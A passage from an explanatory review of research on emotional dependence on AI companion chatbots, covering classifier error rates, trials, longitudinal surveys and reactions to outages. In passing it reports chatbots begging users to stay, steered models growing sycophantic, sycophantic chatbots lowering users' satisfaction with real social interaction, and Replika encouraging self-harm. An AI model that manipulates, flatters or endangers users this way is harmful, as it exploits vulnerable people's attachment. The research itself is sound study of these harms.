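| Not dependent | 499 | 99,351 | 99,850 |
| Total | 634 | 99,366 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 634 flagged users, or about 21%, are dependent. Most flags are wrong because the 0.5% error rate applies to almost everyone, while the 90% success rate applies to only 150 people. Counting every flagged user as dependent would give more than four times the true number.

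Researchers can correct that count if they know the error rates. They subtract the false-positive rate from the share of users flagged, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate:

(0.634% − 0.5%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.005) ≈ 0.15%

But small mistakes about the error rates can greatly distort the corrected estimate. If the true false-positive rate were 0.6% and the researchers assumed 0.5%, their corrected estimate would be about 0.26%, nearly double the real figure. A small set of test examples can't reliably distinguish between those two rates, because a classifier with a 0.5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag only one in 200 ordinary cases, on average.

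The same classifier's flags are correct much more often where dependence is more common. In a group where 5% of users are dependent, about 90% of those flagged would be true cases. It would therefore make more sense to use the classifier on people who have already asked for help, or on another high-risk group, than on everybody. The correction also lets researchers estimate the number of dependent users without knowing which flagged users are dependent, so a tool can be good enough for a survey but a poor basis for deciding what to do about one person.

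### Does it amount to a disorder?

Questionnaires and classifiers can identify people who resemble those with an addiction, but whether they are addicted depends on how addiction is defined. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions of problematic use and of attachment, with attachment defined by all four of its functions. They concluded that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction, and that people's involvement with these systems varies widely instead of following one path from affection to disorder.

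A serious weakness of the review is that nobody can exactly repeat its original search for work from 2010 to 2025, or check what that search missed, because the detailed logs did not survive. In a second phase, the team verified each source against published records, removed a dissertation and a technical healthcare survey, and added a study they had overlooked. That left ten peer-reviewed papers and two preprints, which the team doesn't claim is a complete set. The review is also too early to include the 2026 scales.

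Even a complete search might have reached the same conclusion, because a study can't establish attachment or addiction if its authors never tested for them. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% were lonely and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot. It doesn't show whether anyone had lost control of their use or would have gone to the chatbot first in a crisis. The review is a good reason to stop calling ordinary affection an addiction, but it is weak evidence that nobody is addicted.

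Other researchers think reliance on chatbots already resembles addiction closely enough for the comparison to be useful. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint article from May 2026, points out that chatbots share features with established behavioural addictions, including constant availability and rapid, personal feedback. It also notes that compulsive behaviour can do serious damage even when no drug is involved. But the shared features are features of the product, and many people use such products without becoming addicted.

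Users' reactions to losing a chatbot are more direct evidence of reliance. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay, some users responded with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this to withdrawal, "even if not clinically diagnosable". But people also grieve when a friend moves abroad, so grief alone does not show withdrawal.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three types, centred on escapist roleplay, companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people pursue one question after another. These accounts are better evidence of lost control than enthusiasm or long hours would be. They can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers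 selected entries that already described it, and nobody examined the writers.

Formal recognition of a disorder can take a long time. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed internet gaming disorder as a condition needing more study. The World Health Organization's current classification, which took effect in 2022, includes gaming disorder. Its definition requires impaired control over gaming, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite harm, normally for at least a year.

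There is a good case for addressing reliance on chatbots before there is an agreed diagnosis. A company can stop its chatbot from begging a student to stay in a conversation without first establishing that she is addicted, and a counsellor can help her sleep and get to class whatever her problem is called. Waiting is also a problem because companies can replace a chatbot before researchers have finished studying its effects.

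The case is weaker for measures that single people out. If a company restricted every account flagged in the worked example, it would restrict nearly four people who weren't dependent for each one who was. A diagnostic label could also shame someone into giving up a harmless pleasure, such as talking about football with Replika. Diagnosis matters most for deciding who needs treatment, and a new diagnosis should improve that decision. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for inflexible reliance on one AI relationship, but states that this is not an established syndrome. The editorial hypothesizes that this inflexibility predicts lasting distress or disruption to daily life better than general dependence on AI does. If studies that follow users over time find that it doesn't, clinicians will have little use for the new term.

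## What randomized trials found

In a randomized trial, researchers assign treatments by chance. Lonely people are then about as likely to land in one group as another, so a difference between the groups at the end probably comes from the treatment. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assign. If they assign people to a voice or text chatbot but let them choose how long to talk, they can measure the effect of voice compared with text, but only a correlation between talking time and outcomes.

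### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues randomly gave each of their 981 participants one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, to follow a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or to follow an impersonal one. The aim, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration*, was to learn how a chatbot's features and the way people use it affect them. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial could show whether one version was better than another, but not whether using ChatGPT was better than not using it.

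Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The March 2025 version of the paper reported small differences between the groups. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those using voice ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those using text. A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

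The March analysis may have found a benefit of voice because it adjusted for time spent chatting. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Six minutes a day was therefore typical for the engaging voice group, but a text user who spent that long was keener than most of the text group. If keener users tend to be more dependent, comparing people who spent equal time will make voice look protective even if it has no effect.

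In both versions of the paper, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In the March version, they were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers asked only for at least five minutes of use a day and let participants decide how much more to do, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, a man whose marriage broke up in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and be lonelier by the fourth, both because of the breakup.

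Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues make a similar objection to the March version in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*. They imagine Jonny, a heavy user whose loneliness falls from the maximum score of 32 to 22. Because he is still lonelier than most people, they argue, his heavy use would wrongly count against the chatbot. The example fails because the analysis accounted for starting scores. It estimated that someone who started at 32 would typically finish at about 30, so Jonny's 22 would count in the chatbot's favour. The wider objection still holds, because starting scores don't reflect what happens to people during the month. Ophir and colleagues also warn that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, especially when participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day.

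### Turning the warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, varied how strongly a chatbot showed relationship-seeking behaviour. Such behaviour invites a bond with the user, for example by claiming feelings, describing a personal life or showing investment in the user.

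They did this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. If *h* is the model's own list and *v* is the steering vector, the model carries on from

*h* + λ*v*

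where λ sets the dose. To find *v*, the team used nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one detached reply. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely.

The team applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings anyone can modify, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model behaved as usual at 0, was warmest at 1, and was cold and formal at −1. The team used the vector instead of a simpler written instruction to be warm because users can talk a model out of such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

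The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. In laboratory tests, the sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the dose rose from −1.5 to 1.5, so some of the effects on users may come from flattery.

For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

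In the first session, people rated the warm versions (doses of 0.5 and 1) about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1) on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. People had tired of the warm versions a little and had grown to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful.

Separation distress did not fade in the same way. Each week people rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Over the month, agreement averaged 6.04 points higher for the warm versions than for the cold ones. It also rose by about two points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Some of this may be ordinary sadness at the end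 of something pleasant, since 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at robots that look almost human. Choosing a chatbot's personality by how engaging people find it is riskier because the most engaging dose also produced the most attachment. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, although people could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them.

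At the end of the study, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot or leave. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, so politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

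The team also looked for people who came to like the chatbot less but want it more, the pattern that addiction research links to dependence. Using separation distress as the measure of wanting, they found this pattern in 23.0% of participants. That is less than the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that liking fell in about 41% of people and wanting rose in about 68%.

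The comparison between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Combining a warm version with personal conversations raised this to about one more in every 11. But people can feel sad when conversations end and still be able to do without them.

Warmth had no detectable effect on people's psychosocial health. The warm and cold groups finished with almost identical emotional health, and the estimate rules out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) in either direction. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small. Social health did not differ significantly either. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal group did about as well as people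 who had only one session, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that the group missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

The team gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where real products fall on this range. GPT-4.1 scored one reply to each prompt for relationship-seeking behaviour from 1 to 10, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, which is warmer than ordinary Llama but below the peak at 0.5. One automated judge and one reply per prompt are a limited basis for comparing products. The trend may also have changed since then, because developers can reverse it, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5 less validating.

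### Relief in the short term

Some of the most favourable results come from measuring people just after they have used a chatbot. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, another person, YouTube or nothing at all. They measured how lonely people felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Activity | People | Before | After |
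|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as another person did, though that person was a stranger recruited online. The groups were small, and the chatbot's advantage over YouTube was less than four points. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but they report that the results held when they included those people.

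In another of their experiments, talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day reduced people's loneliness throughout the week. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a helpful chatbot without empathy reduced loneliness a little, and an empathetic one reduced it more.

Relief can last longer when a chatbot helps with one specific problem. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot designed to help people without making them come back. In a trial of 254 adults who had been through a breakup, it offered a single session of about 20 minutes. The chatbot asked about beliefs such as "I'm not good enough", challenged them, suggested other ways to see what had happened and then ended the conversation. After a week, distress had fallen by an average of 9.2 points among those who used the chatbot and 3.7 points among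 those who only filled in surveys. A month later, the difference between the groups had shrunk to 2.6 points. A third of participants had dropped out by the one-week follow-up, and because the comparison group only filled in surveys, the benefit may have come from telling someone about the breakup rather than from this particular method.

### Daily use over several weeks

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. By the end, the groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger and more positive effects on their relationships, but their scores on a separate measure of social health did not change accordingly. They may have noticed real effects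 that the scale didn't capture, or people who enjoy a chatbot may credit it with benefits it didn't produce.

Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing word games. According to De Freitas, the word games were more habit-forming. This is a reason not to treat every companion app as addictive, although the participants had not sought out Replika.

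UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot designed to be an ideal friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, though the chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did.

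Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to offer support in return when talking to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that the chance to give support may be what a chatbot lacks. Students on a campus have many chances to make friends, and the senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, thinks more isolated people might benefit from an AI companion. In 2026, Dunn and Dunigan Folk also published a study of loneliness and chatbots that was observational rather than randomized. It followed adults in four countries for 12 months (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

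The largest trial points towards harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. By the end, the people assigned to talk to AI were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the others, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they nevertheless enjoyed the conversations, and puts the total number of participants at 12,365.

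Before the trial, the *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm. The conversations might help people work through their concerns or keep them dwelling on problems. AI might help people engage with friends and family or replace that contact. Publishing these predictions in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

The trial can't show which part of the assignment caused the harm. The control group had no daily task, so spending time each day on personal troubles might have lowered people's mood even without AI. Participants also knew which group they were in. The trial was designed for 8,000 people to finish, which is enough to detect an average difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant harm could still be small.

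Sycophantic chatbots could make people less satisfied with their social interactions without reducing the time they spend with others. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the comparison is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show that using AI at all lowers satisfaction. But in a separate experiment, 55% of people who tried all three chatbots chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

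### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also test the effect of chatbots by taking them away from existing users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services and checked whether participants had messaged ChatGPT from any device.

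Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. The two groups did not differ significantly in general well-being or working hours.

This is evidence of social displacement, but not necessarily of emotional reliance. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A student who asks her mother for a recipe instead of asking ChatGPT may talk to her for half an hour, even if she never felt close to the chatbot.

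Two features of the trial make the result less certain. People had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out some of those who depended on it most. And 86% of the two-week group finished the last survey of the main trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this. Participants who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, which does not fit well with the idea that loneliness rises steadily with use.

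### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each trial compared:

| Trial | What people did | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One 15-minute chat | Their own feelings beforehand | Lower |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days of Replika | Word games | No difference |
| UBC | Two weeks with Sam | A one-sentence journal | No difference |
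| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days of personal chats | Life as usual | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | Lower |

A chatbot can relieve loneliness temporarily without changing how lonely someone is in general. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after a conversation, whereas most of the longer trials asked about feelings that depend on a person's wider life. In the student trial, Sam improved students' mood but did not change their loneliness.

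Trial size explains some of the remaining disagreement. About 155 people finished the Replika trial, and a two-group trial with that many people in total can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would probably have missed an effect as small as the slight harm Zhao and colleagues found in their very large trial, so both results can be correct.

What people discuss with a chatbot may matter more than the chatbot's manner. In the French trial, everyone assigned to AI talked about personal matters. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who did so ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, while the chatbot's warmth made no difference. This fits the idea that going over one's troubles every day can make them worse. The breakup chatbot also dealt with painful matters, but only once, and it challenged people's beliefs and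 then ended the conversation. A trial could test this explanation by assigning some people to daily personal chats with AI and others to write about the same matters for the same length of time.

Together, these trials suggest that a chatbot can give the average adult real relief for a short time, but that several weeks of daily use do not reliably reduce loneliness and may slightly increase it. The evidence that chatbots can foster attachment is stronger than the evidence that this attachment harms well-being, because Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth clearly affected separation distress but found no effect on psychosocial health.

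### People and harms that trials miss

Participants in these trials differ from the people who cause most concern. The trials recruited adult volunteers, usually paid, and most got a chatbot because researchers assigned it to them. A widower who downloads Replika because he is lonely has a stronger reason to keep using it than someone earning £12 an hour to talk to a chatbot on weekdays. He can also talk to it for five hours a night, whereas the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

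A month-long trial is too short to show whether attachment fades once the novelty wears off, or whether friends stop inviting someone who keeps staying in. Longer trials could answer such questions, but researchers cannot ethically try to make people severely dependent. Kirk and colleagues took the sensible precautions of giving participants a button to stop a conversation and report harm and, at the end, information about relationships with AI. Most people who use chatbots on their own have no similar safeguards.

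Rare harms are especially hard to detect. Suppose 0.15% of people become severely dependent within a year when a chatbot lacks a certain feature, and the feature doubles that risk. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would average 1.5 cases in one group and 3 in the other, a difference that could easily happen by chance. Researchers would need to follow nearly 16,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even the French trial had fewer than half that many people per group, and it lasted four weeks.

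## What studies over months and in daily life found

To study people who chose a chatbot themselves and kept using it, researchers have surveyed users repeatedly, analysed their conversations and read what they post online when a chatbot breaks or changes. But a link between heavy use and loneliness among these users can have several explanations.

### Which comes first?

Suppose a woman talks to Replika for two hours a night and is lonelier than most people she knows. Four explanations are possible:

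| Explanation | Diagram | What repeated surveys would show |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness causes heavy use | loneliness → use | She gets lonelier, then uses it more |
| Heavy use causes loneliness | use → loneliness | She uses it more, then gets lonelier |
| Each causes the other | loneliness ⇄ use | A rise in either comes before a rise in the other |
| Something else causes both | loneliness ← bereavement → use | Both rise after the bereavement |

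A single survey can't show which of the four explanations is right, because heavy users would be lonelier under any of them. Blaming the chatbot when loneliness came first is a mistake called reverse causation.

Repeated surveys can show which change came first, but the earlier change may not have caused the later one. A man caring for his dying father might start confiding in ChatGPT in March and be loneliest in June, after the funeral, because his father's illness and death led to both. To find out whether chatbot use causes loneliness, researchers need to vary people's use at random, as in the trial that blocked AI assistants for two weeks. To test whether loneliness causes use, they could offer a randomly chosen group of lonely people a place in a weekly social group and see whether their chatbot use falls.

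Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year to test for effects in both directions. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

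Together, the two results are compatible with a vicious circle, but neither measure clearly showed the whole circle. A single question is a noisy measure of loneliness, and a very stable scale may be slow to register a real change. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that even small increases in use "made a difference" to loneliness, a stronger claim than an observational study can support.

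### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how large a part the chatbot played in people's daily lives, how much people used it for companionship and how willing they were to confide in it. They assessed well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging.

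People who used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and they also confided in it more and used it more for companionship. About a quarter of those who took part in the follow-up had stopped using it. People who were more engaged with it at follow-up had lower well-being, after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start.

The effect was small. Engagement at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, only indirect links through continued engagement of about −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations. Someone whose engagement began one standard deviation above average would therefore score at most about a twentieth of a point lower on the seven-point well-being scale.

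Less time with other people may explain part of the lower well-being among more engaged users, but Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that it is the main explanation. More engaged users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Together, these two relationships account for about −0.02 of the link between engagement and well-being. After the researchers adjusted for in-person contact, a link of −0.05 to −0.06 remained. It was no longer statistically significant, but was more than twice as large as the part that contact explained.

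The study also can't show that anyone's contact with people fell, because the researchers asked about it only at follow-up, in one question about the past week. Someone who had spent most evenings alone for years would fit the pattern as well as someone who had given up friends for a chatbot.

The researchers measured engagement and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so low well-being might also have driven the engagement. When they replaced engagement at follow-up with simulated values for earlier in the year, the link between engagement and well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as the values moved closer to engagement at the start. This could happen if low well-being drove engagement, or if the chatbot's effects wear off quickly.

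Almost 63% of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they were no longer active on the survey platform. The most intensive users were less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for differences they had measured, but not for what happened to people after the first survey. The study would understate the harm if people left because their lives had got worse, or overstate it if they left because they had made new friends.

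An earlier study from the same Stanford group suggests that people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions may be most at risk. Their well-being was lower, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). But the study surveyed people only once, and people with few friends and a strong need for support have other reasons to be unhappy.

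### From attachment to problematic use

People can grow fond of a chatbot within weeks without becoming more dependent. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), a study led largely by Microsoft researchers, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 adults to discuss social and emotional matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least 10 minutes a day for five weeks. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would.

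Ratings of attachment to AI rose by an average of 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. By the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached. One wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." But about 15% of each group reported at least one symptom of dependence, and dependence scores rose no more in one group than in the other.

The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference in dependence. The difference in attachment may be partly due to differences in the questions. The first group rated the chatbot they had been using, while the others rated AI in general, and it is easier to feel attached to something specific.

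A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the same people for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. They found no lasting difference between the two groups and little problematic use overall. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale.

People's reasons for using AI at the end of the original study did predict their scores. Those who had used it at all for company, or to escape stress and other problems, scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale than those who hadn't. Even a stronger interest in practical help predicted a higher score. For every type of motive, using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for more of the link between motive and score than frequency of use did.

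This suggests that a company would learn more by noticing a shift from practical to emotional use than by counting hours. But Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't show that one led to the other. They measured problematic use only once, and some people may have had the problem before the study began. The two measures also overlap, because the scale the researchers based their measure of problematic use on treats turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety as a possible sign of a problem. They left out the scale's questions about distress without access and failed attempts to cut down, which would have been better evidence of lost control.

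The people who dropped out were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and more of them had reported a mental-health condition, so the study provides little evidence about severe problems. It is still a reason not to assume that only people who set out to find a companion are at risk.

### How much users differ

OpenAI's analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use found that emotional conversations were concentrated among a small number of people. In late 2024, Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on at least one day.

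The researchers then looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy ChatGPT users who spoke mainly English. Most didn't talk to the chatbot as they would to a friend. For most of the emotional signs the classifiers checked for, the typical heavy user showed the sign in fewer than 1% of conversations, if at all. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

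A survey with 4,076 responses had similar results. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group thought of it as a friend. The survey was an optional pop-up shown only on the website, although advanced voice mode was at first available only on phones.

Phang and colleagues also tracked heavy users for up to three months. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or became less common, which counts against the idea that heavy use normally becomes more emotional. But some decline was likely anyway, because people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use and may have been going through an unusually emotional time. A small group showed more emotional signs over time, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives explained the increases.

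Differences between users also appear in a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who talked to AI for social purposes. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, used a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, and found five profiles. The table gives each profile's average loneliness and its average sense of closeness and care, both out of 7:

| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Closeness and care |
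|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the AI as an object | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |
| Practical and disengaged | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Practical and neutral | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Casually intimate | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Closely bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |

The people with the closest bonds with the AI were the least lonely, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that attachment isolates people. They also found the AI the most useful, so practical and emotional use went together. Even they were unsure whether it could feel anything, rating its capacity for feelings at 3.94 out of 7.

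But the profiles explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, and the closely bonded group contained about 30 people. The closeness questions asked how talking to the AI affected people's sense of connection, so people with a strong bond would be expected to score highly. The companionship measure covers good experiences, so someone who couldn't stop using a chatbot they no longer enjoyed might score low on it. Because the researchers surveyed people only once, they couldn't tell whether a close bond made people less lonely or whether people with good social lives found such bonds easier to enjoy.

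### When a chatbot breaks or changes

Outages and updates are natural experiments. Researchers don't control them, but they change users' circumstances much as an experiment would. A user's distress doesn't cause Character.AI's servers to fail, so if distress jumps during an outage, reverse causation is an unlikely explanation.

When Character.AI went down on 10 June 2025, posting on a Reddit forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the normal rate of about 33 posts an hour, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The forum had about 2.5 million members. Many posts during outages described anxiety, low mood or restlessness, and some described lost sleep or neglected responsibilities.

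The size of the surge is weak evidence of dependence, because people also rush online when a bank's app fails, mostly to ask whether it is down for everyone. Thirty times the normal rate is about 1,000 posts an hour, or one for every 2,500 members. The descriptions of symptoms are better evidence, but the institute doesn't report what share of posts contained them. Some could have been jokes, and nobody assessed the people who posted them.

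Reactions to lasting changes are more informative. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a Harvard study, led by Julian De Freitas, of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023 and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum.

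Some of that was ordinary annoyance at a worse product, but posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also increased. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing such a loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These are shares of posts by people who were already upset, so they don't show how many users an update harmed. De Freitas adds that people on Reddit probably use chatbots more heavily than most users do, and that word choice is not a clinical assessment.

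*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 30 shutdowns, restrictions and other changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The researchers used earlier posts and unrelated Reddit forums to estimate what people would have written if nothing had changed. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. The increases were generally larger when users lost more of what had sustained the relationship and, for several outcomes, when the company gave less help with the transition.

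The way the researchers chose the events probably inflates the average. They counted a change only if users lost access completely or a negative reaction to it was already documented. The results therefore describe upsetting changes, and many updates may cause no distress.

These studies are good evidence that some people who chose their own chatbots suffer separation distress, but they don't show that those people would have been better off without one. People also grieve when a dog dies, and few would conclude that they should never have had the dog. With chatbots, though, a company can take away or alter thousands of companions on the same day and can decide how much warning to give.

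### Evidence of benefit

Many users say that a chatbot has helped them, and a few say it helped keep them alive. The best-known evidence is a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of students who used Replika. Most of the students were lonely, and some credited the chatbot with easing their suicidal thoughts. Kirk and colleagues also include this benefit in their summary of the case for AI companions.

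These accounts deserve weight, because preventing even a few suicides would matter more than a slight rise in average loneliness. People who have been in crisis also know things about the experience that a questionnaire wouldn't capture. But a student who talked to Replika instead of acting on a suicidal thought can't know what he would have done without it. He might have called his sister, or the thought might have passed. The survey also had no comparison group, and it covered people who used the app, so it would tend to miss anyone who had found it useless or harmful and left.

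An analysis of nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021, described in Scientific American, found that many users praised the app for supporting them through mental-health problems and making them feel less alone. Several preferred it to friends because it listened without judging. In other posts, users described Replika encouraging self-harm. De Freitas and colleagues found signs in app reviews that AI companions relieve loneliness. But people who write posts or reviews aren't typical users, and few could compare their lives with and without the app.

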